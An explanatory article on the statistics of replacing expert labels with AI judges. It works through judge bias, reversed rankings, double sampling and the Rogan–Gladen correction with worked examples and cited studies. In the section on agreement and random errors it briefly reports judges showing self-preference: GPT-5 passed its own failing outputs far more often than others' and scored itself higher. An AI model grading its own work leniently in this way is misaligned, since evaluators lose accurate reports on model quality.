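# Statistical limits on replacing ground-truth labels with weaker AI judges

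## The evaluation problem and the quantities used

An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output of another AI model. Evaluators use judges because a language model can answer ten thousand questions in hours, while the people qualified to mark the answers may need months and charge by the hour. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its common name, "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The paper tested judges as a substitute for human ratings of chatbot replies. It found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

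AI judges now grade professional work as well. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 tasks, such as reading blueprints or building financial workbooks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades the files produced by Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and two other models. The tasks have 14,284 pass/fail criteria in total, so grading all four models once takes about 57,000 verdicts. Human experts checked the judge on 50 of the tasks.

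A ground-truth label is the trusted verdict on an answer, which the evaluation aims to reproduce. It may come from an expert, from running a program against its tests, or from a proof checker, which is software that verifies a formal proof step by step. An AI judge's verdict is cheap but can be wrong. The true score, b, is the share of the evaluated model's answers that are correct by ground truth.

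Human opinions are treated as "ground truth" by convention. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that human graders agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and treats the result as the truth. How reasonable this is depends on the task. The experts who checked the MKA judge agreed with one another on 99.8% of criteria, because the criteria name exact values and required fields. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, experts judged which of two pieces of work was better, and agreed 71% of the time.

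### What labels and verdicts cost

Each expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to grade AI output, advertised an average rate of $86 an hour, with postings from $10 to $150 (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). At one hour and $86 per label, 300 labels cost about $26,000 and 10,000 labels cost $860,000, before any intermediary's fee.

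AI verdicts cost several orders of magnitude less than human ones. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three lower-priced LLM judges over 5,003 criterion checks, at roughly $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand verdicts. The texts were fairly short (chemistry answers, essays, chat replies). A judge that has to open spreadsheets and render slides will cost more, but it should still cost less than human grading. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, report that their best AI grader cost less than a thousandth as much as non-expert human graders and matched or beat them in several cases. They still call expert graders the gold standard. OpenAI likewise does not consider GDPval's automated grader a full substitute for experts.

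### What 300 labels can establish

Suppose a new model has answered 10,000 questions and the budget covers 300 ground-truth labels. The evaluator picks 300 answers at random, has experts label them, and reports the share that are correct. The model's true score, which the evaluator does not know, is b = 0.90.

The reported share will miss 0.90 by some amount that depends on which 300 answers came up. Code each label as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. A label then equals 1 with probability b, in which case it lies 1 − b above the average, and equals 0 with probability 1 − b, in which case it lies b below. The variance of one label, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is therefore b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b², which simplifies to b(1 − b). Averaging n independent labels divides the variance by n, and the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the miss:

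standard error = √(b(1 − b)/n) = √(0.90 × 0.10/300) = 0.0173

The standard error is 1.73 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score, calculated with the observed share in place of the unknown b. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a sample that scored exactly 90% would give a range from 86.6% to 93.4%. The scores of two competing models can easily differ by less than the width of that range.

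The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many labels, 1,200 in this case. Narrowing the interval to one point either way takes about 3,460 labels, which would cost close to $300,000 at the price above.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent draws and that the evaluator wants to know about questions of this kind in general. Miller found that when questions come in related groups, such as several about the same passage of text, the correct standard error can be more than three times what the formula gives. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed list of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. It finds that the formula is valid for the wider universe but overstates the standard error for the fixed list. The distinction hardly matters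 in the running example, because the experts have labelled only 3% of the 10,000 answers. If the evaluator cared only about those 10,000 answers, the standard error would fall from 1.73 points to 1.71.

### The quantities that describe a judge

An AI judge then gives a verdict on all 10,000 answers, so 300 answers have both a label and a verdict, and the other 9,700 have only a verdict. The usual symbols for these counts are n = 300 and N = 9,700. The evaluator also uses the labelled answers as the calibration set to estimate how the judge errs.

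With the error rates chosen for the example, the verdicts would fall on average as follows.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by ground truth | 8,280 | 720 | 9,000 |
| Wrong by ground truth | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Total | 8,580 | 1,420 | 10,000 |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row in full. For the two rows above it, the evaluator has only the calibration set, which will contain about 270 correct answers and 30 wrong ones.

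Sensitivity (Se) is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, here 8,280 of 9,000, or 0.92. Specificity (Sp) is the share of wrong answers that it fails, here 700 of 1,000, or 0.70. The MKA judge's sensitivity and specificity are closer together, at about 0.98 and 0.93. Measured against the majority view of three experts, it wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that the work met and wrongly passed 7.1% of those that the work did not meet.

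The pass rate (r) is the share of all answers that the judge passes, rightly or wrongly:

r = b·Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp) = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.858

An evaluator who simply trusted the judge would report 85.8% as the model's score.

Judge bias is the pass rate minus the true score, r − b. In the example it is 0.858 − 0.900, or −4.2 points, because the judge fails 720 correct answers and passes only 300 wrong ones. In the MKA check the bias was positive, at about +1 point, because false passes made up 2.4% of all criteria and false fails 1.4%.

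Agreement (A) is the share of answers on which verdict and ground truth coincide:

A = b·Se + (1 − b)·Sp = 0.828 + 0.070 = 0.898

Studies of judges report this number more than any other, and it varies widely. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. On the two sets of yes/no criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch used, their three LLM judges scored between 70% and 80%. The MKA judge reached 96.2%, but Singh and colleagues checked it mostly on high-weight criteria with a balanced mix of passes and fails. They caution that the figure may not hold exactly for minor formatting checks. The judge in the example, at just under 90%, is decent by these standards.

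Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1, here 0.62. It measures how much more often the judge passes a correct answer (92% of the time) than a wrong one (30%). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a J of 0, yet its agreement on this model would be 0.90, slightly higher than the real judge's.

The correlation (ρ) is the ordinary Pearson correlation between verdict and ground truth over one model's answers, with both coded as 0 or 1. For two yes/no quantities it reduces to J multiplied by a factor that depends on how often each of them equals 1:

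ρ = J·√(b(1 − b)/(r(1 − r))) = 0.62 × √(0.0900/0.1218) = 0.53

So a judge that agrees with the experts nine times in ten can still have a correlation only a little above one half.

The label-saving factor is the number of labels an evaluation would need without the judge, divided by the number it would need with the judge, for the same precision. Suppose a method combined the judge's verdicts with the 300 labels and reduced the standard error from 1.73 points to 1.22. Achieving that with labels alone would take 600 labels, so the factor would be 2. With the same method, an evaluator satisfied with a standard error of 1.73 points would need to buy only 150 labels. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calls this the "sample efficiency factor" and defines it as the variance of the labels-only estimate divided by the variance of the estimate that uses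 the judge.

### Question answering, preferences and safety tests

These definitions apply to any meaning of "correct", as long as each answer is scored 1 or 0. Dorner and colleagues therefore treat three common kinds of evaluation together.

In question answering, the label is 1 when the model's answer is correct, and b is ordinary accuracy. The judge can either grade the model's answer or answer the question itself, so that its answer serves as the key. Dorner and colleagues used the second method on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replacing the official key with the judge model's answers.

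In a pairwise comparison, a person sees responses from two models to the same prompt and picks the better one. The label is 1 when the evaluated model wins, and b is that model's win rate. Sensitivity is the share of the model's human-judged wins that the AI judge also scores as wins. Lee and colleagues applied this form of their method to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots.

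In a safety test, the prompts are designed to draw out harmful behaviour, the label is 1 when the response is safe, and b is the share of safe responses. Specificity is the main concern here, because a judge with a specificity of 0.70 would pass three in ten unsafe responses as safe. HarmBench, one of the four expert-graded test sets in the RAND study, is a benchmark of this kind.

Rubric grading also fits, with each criterion treated as an answer. Grades on a scale of one to five do not fit directly, but Lee and colleagues extend their method to more than two categories, and an evaluator can also convert the grades to pass or fail by choosing a passing grade.

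In every setting, sensitivity and specificity describe how a judge performs on a particular model's answers to a particular set of questions. Both may change when the judge grades another model with different habits and mistakes.

### How far verdicts can replace labels

The evaluator in the example has two estimates. The one from the 300 labels is unbiased but noisy, with a standard error of 1.73 points. The one from the judge's 10,000 verdicts has a standard error of 0.35 points, but it centres on 85.8% when the true value is 90%. A debiased estimate uses the labels to remove the judge's bias while keeping as much of the verdicts' precision as possible. The question is how many of the 300 labels the evaluator could then do without.

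The answer depends heavily on how good the judge is compared with the model it grades. When a new model is the strongest available, any judge is likely to be weaker in at least some respects, and the least is known in advance about how the model behaves. Dorner and colleagues count a judge as no better than the model when its agreement A is no higher than the model's true score b (A ≤ b). This comparison is most natural for questions with two possible answers, where a judge that grades by answering the question itself has an agreement equal to its own accuracy. It makes less sense when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, the MKA judge works from a rubric that states the expected values, and its agreement was 96%, while the work it graded met only 66% of the criteria.

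The running example narrowly meets the condition, with A = 0.898 and b = 0.900. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the condition holds and labels are drawn at random, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the evaluator collects. This evaluator therefore needs at least 150 labels.

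## Why raw judge scores cannot replace labels

Collecting more verdicts reduces the random error in the judge's raw pass rate, but it does not reduce the judge bias. That bias remains in the model's score if an evaluator reports the raw pass rate without buying any labels, which may be tempting because verdicts are so cheap.

In the running example, the pass rate is 0.858, so a raw score based on 100 verdicts has a standard error of √(0.858 × 0.142/100), or 3.5 points. A typical 95% interval would run from 79.0% to 92.6%, which includes the true score of 90%. With 1,000 verdicts the interval narrows to 83.6–88.0%, and with 10,000 to 85.1–86.5%, both of which exclude the true score. As the judge grades more answers, the raw score converges to 85.8%, and the evaluator becomes more confident in an estimate that is 4.2 points too low.

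A random sample of 51 labels has a standard error of 4.2 points, the same size as the bias. So on this model, unlimited judge verdicts are about as accurate as 51 labels, which would cost around $4,400 at $86 each.

The bias also depends on how good the model is, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are fixed. A judge with sensitivity 0.92 and specificity 0.70 gives a model with true score b a pass rate of r = 0.30 + 0.62b. A model with a true score of 50% gets 61%, while a perfect model gets 92%. This judge overrates every model below about 79% and underrates every model above it, so adding a fixed four points to every raw score would not correct the bias. Lee and colleagues show the same pattern for a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, where the crossover is at 75%.

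Raw judge scores may be enough to tell which of two models is better. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, and J is above zero, the better model still gets the higher pass rate. For example, models with true pass rates of 90% and 95% would score 85.8% and 88.9%, which keeps their order but narrows the gap from 5 points to 3.1. The order can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between the models, which is known as differential error.

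### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues proved that a fairly accurate judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. In their example, each question has two possible answers, and the judge's answers are used as the answer key. Every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions that the judge gets wrong.

On the questions that the judge answers correctly, the model gives the same answer and passes. On the rest, the key is wrong. A model that answers one of these correctly contradicts the key and fails. A model that answers incorrectly must have picked the same wrong answer as the judge, because there is only one, so it passes. The raw score is therefore

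raw score = judge's accuracy + (1 − b)

The last term is the model's error rate, so each mistake raises the score. A judge that is 84% accurate would score 100 questions as follows.

| True score | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Judge bias | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16 | 0 | +16 | 100% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | +4 | 94% |
| 95% | 5 | 11 | −6 | 89% |
| 100% | 0 | 16 | −16 | 84% |

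A model that repeats all the judge's mistakes gets full marks, and a perfect model comes last.

Real models tend towards this assumption, though they do not fit it exactly. Dorner and colleagues cite earlier work by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, who observed that a more accurate classifier is mostly right wherever a less accurate one is right. Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on the MMLU questions used by HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected by chance on four-option questions. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

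Having four options instead of two weakens the reversal but does not necessarily remove it. Suppose the 84% judge and a better model choose the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, and the model is still right wherever the judge is. A 90% model then scores 84 + 0.6 × 10 = 90%, and a 95% model scores 84 + 0.6 × 5 = 87%. A model's raw score rises when it gains correct answers on questions the judge gets right, but falls or stays the same when it gains them on questions the judge gets wrong. Strong models already answer most easy questions correctly, so more of their further gains are likely to be on questions the judge gets wrong.

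Kim and colleagues also used each company's most accurate model to judge the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself and underrate more accurate ones. This compresses the scores but doesn't necessarily change their order, so it is weaker evidence against relying on raw judge scores than an incorrect ranking.

In two tests on MMLU with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that scoring models against a judge's answers instead of the true labels heavily disturbed their ranking. In the first test, which was partly artificial, GPT-4, at 84% accuracy, judged Claude Sonnet and a series of invented improvements on it, made by changing some of its wrong answers to correct ones. In the second, more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, at 79% accuracy, judged the ten models that led HELM's MMLU ranking in July 2024. It did not completely reverse the order of these ten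 models.

### What an agreement rate guarantees

In the table above, the judge agrees with ground truth on 84% of questions for every model it grades, yet its bias ranges from +16 to −16 points. The bias is the share of false passes minus the share of false fails. If the agreement rate is A, these two shares add up to 1 − A, so the bias can be as large as 1 − A in either direction. It reaches that limit when all the errors are of one kind.

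Dorner and colleagues proved that both extremes are possible for any true score b, provided that there are enough wrong answers for the upward bias (b ≤ A) and enough correct ones for the downward bias (1 − b ≤ A). The judge in the running example disagrees with the experts on 10.2% of answers. Its actual bias is −4.2 points, but a judge with the same agreement rate could have given the same model a raw score anywhere from 79.8% to 99.8%. The upper limit is 9.8 points above the true score, rather than 10.2, because only 10% of the answers are wrong.

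Comparing two models doubles the possible error, since the judge may overrate one and underrate the other. If the judge agrees with the true labels at rate A on each model, agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − A). For example, a judge may have 95% agreement on each of two models whose true scores are 88% and 95%. If all its errors on the weaker model are false passes and all its errors on the stronger one are false fails, the raw scores are 93% and 90%, which reverses the order. Leading models are often only two points apart, and the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each to guarantee their order.

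Few judges come near that standard. The MKA judge's 96.2% agreement guarantees the correct order only for models more than 7.6 points apart. This is a worst case, and the judge's actual bias was only about one point, but measuring that bias required expert labels. High agreement can also hide a strong preference for particular models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched the results of coding tests 97% of the time, but wrongly passed its own failures about 20 times as often as those of unrelated models.

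### Random errors do much less harm

A judge can also rank models well despite low accuracy. Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that gave the correct MMLU answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. It was much less accurate than GPT-4 or Llama 3 70B, but it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

The judge's mistakes did not depend on which model it was grading. For every model, a correct answer had a 60% chance of passing, and a wrong answer had a 13% chance (0.40/3), because it passed only if it matched the judge's random choice. A 90% model would therefore score about 55.3% and a 95% model about 57.7%. Neither score is a usable estimate of accuracy, but together they rank the models correctly. The gap has shrunk from five points to 2.3, so the evaluator needs more questions to detect it reliably. Dorner and Hardt had shown in earlier work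 that, for questions with two possible answers, enough data will produce the correct ranking whenever the judge's errors are independent of the models' performance and it is wrong less than half the time.

An evaluator who ranks models by raw scores is therefore assuming that the judge's errors do not depend on which model it is scoring. There are many reasons to doubt this. On HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Judges can also favor certain formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for human annotators.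 A model that often uses bullet points would benefit from such a judge.

### Misordered models in recent evaluations

In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge affected the scores of five of the strongest models of the time. The models answered 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and two judges compared each final answer with a reference answer. One judge was Omni-Judge, a small open model trained for this benchmark, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

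| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Omni-Judge ranked Gemini 3 Pro third, just behind GPT-5, but when GPT-5 mini was the judge, Gemini ranked first by three points. Random error does not explain the difference, since the 95% intervals extend only about one point either way. On the hardest quarter of the problems, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and Kimi about four points higher.

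To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases, excluding those with a faulty problem or reference answer. Usually it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal, and in one case it rejected a fraction only because it was written differently from the reference.

The evidence that Omni-Judge ranked Gemini wrongly is strong, but it is indirect because the mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers. On those answers, the two judges' disagreements mostly cancelled out, so their scores differed by one point. Gemini's first-place ranking depends on GPT-5 mini also being the better judge of Gemini's answers, which seems likely given how Omni-Judge fails.

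The winner can change with the judge on chat benchmarks as well. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, and found that they put three different models in first place. At most one of those models can be the best. The judges agreed more on another benchmark, MindEval, where four of the five ranked the models in the same order.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compares model rankings from five AI judges with the ranking from human votes, using the same 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons between nine models from 2025. Of the 36 pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ordered two differently from the human ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each differed on six pairs, and GPT-6 Luna differed on 15, close to the 18 expected of a random ranking.

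These votes record what users liked, so a judge that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong about which answer is correct. The larger Claude models may give accuracy more weight than casual voters do, though Han and Kim did not test this. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off. The same model reached 96% agreement in the MKA check, where it had detailed grading criteria, so high agreement on one task does not guarantee high agreement on another.

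Han and Kim also tested whether more verdicts would help. They drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 comparisons from 23 pairs of models where the human preference was clear. Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably picked the voters' favourite in 22 of the pairs with only 25 verdicts. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to pick it reliably in 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at every sample size available. Thousands of verdicts might have corrected the result for some of those pairs, but where a judge consistently prefers the other model, more verdicts will only confirm its preference.

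Evaluators without labels often check a result by asking a judge from another company. A second judge exposed most of Luna's wrong conclusions. Comparing Haiku with Flash-Lite exposed no errors, because they agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong. An evaluator who saw only the verdicts could not have known which case applied. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

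## Correcting for judge error with double sampling and misclassification formulas

Survey statisticians dealt with this problem long before AI judges existed, because surveys often rely on a cheap measurement that is sometimes wrong. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013) credits Bross with showing in 1954 that such errors can seriously bias standard estimates. The US agency that counts farms still assumed that its annual June survey classified every farm correctly. In 2007, the numbers of farms from the survey and the farm census differed by more than sampling error could explain.

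Statisticians addressed this problem with double sampling, or two-phase sampling, which takes a cheap measurement of everyone in a large sample and then an accurate measurement of a random part of it. A survey might ask 10,000 households one question about income and record every purchase that 300 of them make in a month. Jerzy Neyman published the theory in 1938 and reprinted it in *Lectures and conferences on mathematical statistics and probability* (1952).

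*Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) describes a case much like AI judging. Norway's administrative registers record whether each person is in the labour force, but late updates and differing definitions make them inaccurate. Quarterly interviews give the accurate answer for a sample of people. In the running example, the judge's 10,000 verdicts correspond to the register and the 300 expert labels to the interviews.

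### Tenenbein's estimator

In 1970 the statistician Aaron Tenenbein worked out double sampling for yes/no data. His method sorts the labelled answers by the judge's verdict, finds the share that is truly correct in each group, and averages the two shares, weighting each by how common that verdict is among all the answers.

Suppose the 300 labels in the running example came out like this:

| | Labelled answers | Correct by ground truth | Share correct |
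|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 250 | 241 | 96.4% |
| Judge failed | 50 | 25 | 50.0% |
| Total | 300 | 266 | 88.7% |

An evaluator who ignored the judge would report 88.7%. But the judge failed 16.7% of these 300 answers, compared with 14.2% of all 10,000. By bad luck the sample contains too many failed answers, which are less often correct, so 88.7% is probably too low. Tenenbein's estimator keeps the two shares from the last column and replaces the sample's mix of verdicts with the full set's:

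0.858 × 0.964 + 0.142 × 0.500 = 0.898

The result, 89.8%, is closer to the true score of 90%.

The method uses the verdicts only to sort answers into groups, so it doesn't matter whether the judge is harsh or lenient. A harsh judge puts more correct answers in the failed group, and the labels show how many. If the verdicts carry no information, the two groups have about the same share of correct answers, and the estimate is roughly what the labels alone would give. The estimate is a weighted average of the two shares, so it always lies between 0 and 100%.

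Double sampling needs labelled answers both from those the judge passes and from those it fails. If the judge fails only 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 labelled answers would include about three that it failed, and an estimate of the share of failed answers that are actually correct would be close to a guess. Erdem (1984), in *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data*, counted the share as zero whenever a group had no labels, and found in simulations that the estimates tended to be too low.

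### How much precision the verdicts add

Tenenbein also derived the estimator's variance in large samples. In the form that Swensen gives, translated into the symbols used here, it is

variance = b(1 − b) × [(1 − K)/n + K/(n + N)]

Tenenbein called K the reliability coefficient. It is the squared correlation between verdict and ground truth, ρ², which is 0.284 in the running example.

The formula splits the variance of a label into two parts. Before seeing the verdict, an evaluator faces a variance of b(1 − b) = 0.090 for each answer. Once the verdict is known, less uncertainty remains. Among passed answers 96.5% are correct on average, so the variance there is only 0.034. Among failed answers 50.7% are correct, and the variance is 0.250, about as high as it can be. Weighted by the size of the groups, the remaining variance is

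0.858 × 0.034 + 0.142 × 0.250 = 0.064

This is 72% of the original 0.090, and that share is the 1 − K in the formula. Only the labels can reduce this part, so the formula divides it by n = 300. The other 28% comes from the difference between the two groups, and all 10,000 verdicts help average it out.

The standard error is therefore

√(0.090 × [0.716/300 + 0.284/10,000]) = 0.0147

or 1.47 points, compared with 1.73 for the labels alone. Reaching 1.47 points without the judge would take 414 labels, so the label-saving factor is 1.38. An evaluator content with 1.73 points could buy 217 labels instead of 300 and save about $7,100 at $86 each.

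Even an unlimited number of verdicts would remove only the second term in the brackets, and the standard error would still round to 1.47. The label-saving factor would then be 1/(1 − K), or 1.40. This formula follows directly from Tenenbein's variance, and researchers now use it for AI judges, usually writing it as 1/(1 − ρ²).

Swensen calculated the effect for three invented populations in which K was 0.40, 0.51 and 0.77. With a very large register and new interviewees for each survey, using the register cut the variance of the estimated change between two surveys to 1 − K of what interviews alone would give, or 60%, 49% and 23%.

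The cheap measurements must also cost little enough for double sampling to save money. For a judge with K = 0.284, double sampling beats buying labels alone only if a verdict costs less than about a twelfth of a label. This requirement constrained field surveys, but it rarely matters for AI judges. At $4.11 per thousand verdicts, the highest price in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, an $86 label costs as much as 20,000 verdicts. Erdem gives the most economical ratio of accurate to cheap measurements as √((1 − K)/(K × R)), where R is the number of cheap measurements that cost as much as one accurate one. For this judge at these prices, the best ratio is about 90 verdicts per label.

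Erdem studied a three-step version, in which satellite images might cover a whole region, aerial photographs part of it, and ground visits a few fields. In AI evaluation, a cheap judge would label every answer, a more expensive judge some of them, and experts a few. In six worked cases, adding the middle step reduced the cost of reaching a given precision by at most 12% compared with double sampling, and in three of them it raised the cost.

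### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Epidemiologists often have a screening test result for everyone in a study but no accurate diagnosis for anyone, and they know the test's error rates only from separate research. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave a correction. When an AI judge grades answers, a correct answer corresponds to a person with the disease, and a pass from the judge corresponds to a positive test.

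Collecting the terms that contain b in the equation for the pass rate gives

r = (1 − Sp) + J·b

which is r = 0.30 + 0.62b for the judge in the running example. Solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

b = (r + Sp − 1)/J

With the running example's true error rates, the estimator gives (0.858 + 0.70 − 1)/0.62 = 0.90, exactly the true score. Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges.

The evaluator does not know the true error rates, however, and has to estimate them from the calibration set. In the sample above, the judge passed 241 of the 266 correct answers, a sensitivity of 0.906, and failed 25 of the 34 wrong ones, a specificity of 0.735. It passed 85.9% of the other 9,700 answers. The estimator then gives

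(0.859 + 0.735 − 1)/0.641 = 0.926

The same 300 labels that produced 89.8% with Tenenbein's method now produce 92.6%. By chance, the judge marked a slightly larger share of correct answers wrong in this sample than it does in general, so the correction for those errors was too large.

### Why Rogan–Gladen estimates are unstable

The estimator divides by J, which magnifies any error in the numerator. A one-point error in the pass rate changes the estimated score by 1.6 points when J is 0.62 and by five points when J is 0.2. Variance is in squared units, so it grows as 1/J². The formula is undefined when J = 0.

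Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, restate the variance from the 1978 paper. If the calibration set contains n₁ correct answers and n₀ wrong ones, it is

variance = [r(1 − r)/N + b²·Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − b)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / J²

With about 270 correct and 30 wrong answers, the standard error in the running example is 2.81 points, higher than the 1.73 points from ignoring the judge. Uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity accounts for 73% of the variance, uncertainty about its specificity for 23%, and the verdicts for 4%. If the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would be less than 0.6 points.

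This problem can arise even with a good test. Edwards and colleagues applied the estimator to a survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had measured the test's sensitivity at 0.94 and its specificity at 0.97, so J was 0.91. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the separate study included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If two had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been about −1%.

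The estimate is negative whenever the observed pass rate is lower than the estimated 1 − Sp, and it exceeds 100% whenever the pass rate is higher than the estimated sensitivity. Neither is likely in the running example with 300 labels. With only 30 labels, of which 27 were on correct answers, the estimated sensitivity would fall below the pass rate about one time in six. An impossible estimate may simply result from a small calibration set. As Edwards and colleagues point out, it can also mean that the error rates come from a population unlike the one under study, and rounding 104% down to 100% hides this sign of a possible mismatch.

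Epidemiologists have long known about these weaknesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites two of their findings. In 2003, Matthias Greiner showed that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one, because the correction can add more error through variance than it removes by reducing bias. In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel showed that the variance scales with 1/J² and derived confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the error rates.

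Fiedler found the same instability with AI judges. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two judges graded the answers of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The judges had J values of only 0.09 and 0.18, and the Rogan–Gladen intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

### The information that Rogan–Gladen leaves out

The table compares the methods in the running example. To apply Greiner's warning, the last column gives the number of labels each method needs for its typical error to fall below that of the judge's raw pass rate. The raw pass rate has a typical error of 4.2 points, nearly all of it bias.

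| Method | Standard error with 300 labels | Labels needed for the same precision without the judge | Labels needed to beat the raw pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.73 points | 300 | 51 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.81 points | 114 | about 130 |
| Tenenbein | 1.47 points | 414 | about 37 |

The Rogan–Gladen and Tenenbein estimators use the same labels and verdicts, so the difference between them must be in how they use this data. *Estimating from Cross-Sectional Categorical Data Subject to Misclassification and Double Sampling*, by Tzavidis and Lin, distinguishes two ways to describe a fallible measurement: by the probability of each verdict given the truth, as sensitivity and specificity do, or by the probability of each truth given the verdict, which Tenenbein's method estimates.

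To estimate sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator splits the calibration set into correct and wrong answers and measures how often the judge is right in each group. The calculation would be the same if someone had deliberately picked 266 correct answers and 34 wrong ones. But the evaluator picked the 300 answers at random, so the fact that 266 were correct is direct evidence about the true score, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator doesn't use it.

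Adding that evidence back recovers the lost precision. The labels-only estimate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate have nearly independent errors, so the best way to combine them is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. In the running example, the weights are 72% for the labels and 28% for Rogan–Gladen. The combined estimate for the sample above is 0.72 × 88.7 + 0.28 × 92.6 = 89.8%, with a standard error of 1.47 points, and both figures match Tenenbein's.

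The variance formulas also show that, with unlimited verdicts, Rogan–Gladen has (1 − K)/K times the variance of the labels alone. It therefore improves on ignoring the judge only if K is greater than one half, which requires a correlation above 0.71. Dorner and colleagues proved that the label-saving factor is at most two for judges no better than the model, which is equivalent to K being at most one half. Where that limit applies, an evaluator who estimates the error rates from a random calibration set gains nothing from Rogan–Gladen.

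*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that Rogan–Gladen has the largest variance of the five corrections it compared, unless the judge is perfect. It also derived the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples using only the judge's verdicts and labels for randomly chosen answers. For yes/no verdicts, the paper's estimator that reaches this minimum is the same as Tenenbein's, so a more elaborate formula cannot reduce the number of labels needed any further in this setting. Further improvement requires a more informative judge, additional information about the answers, or a better choice of which answers to label.

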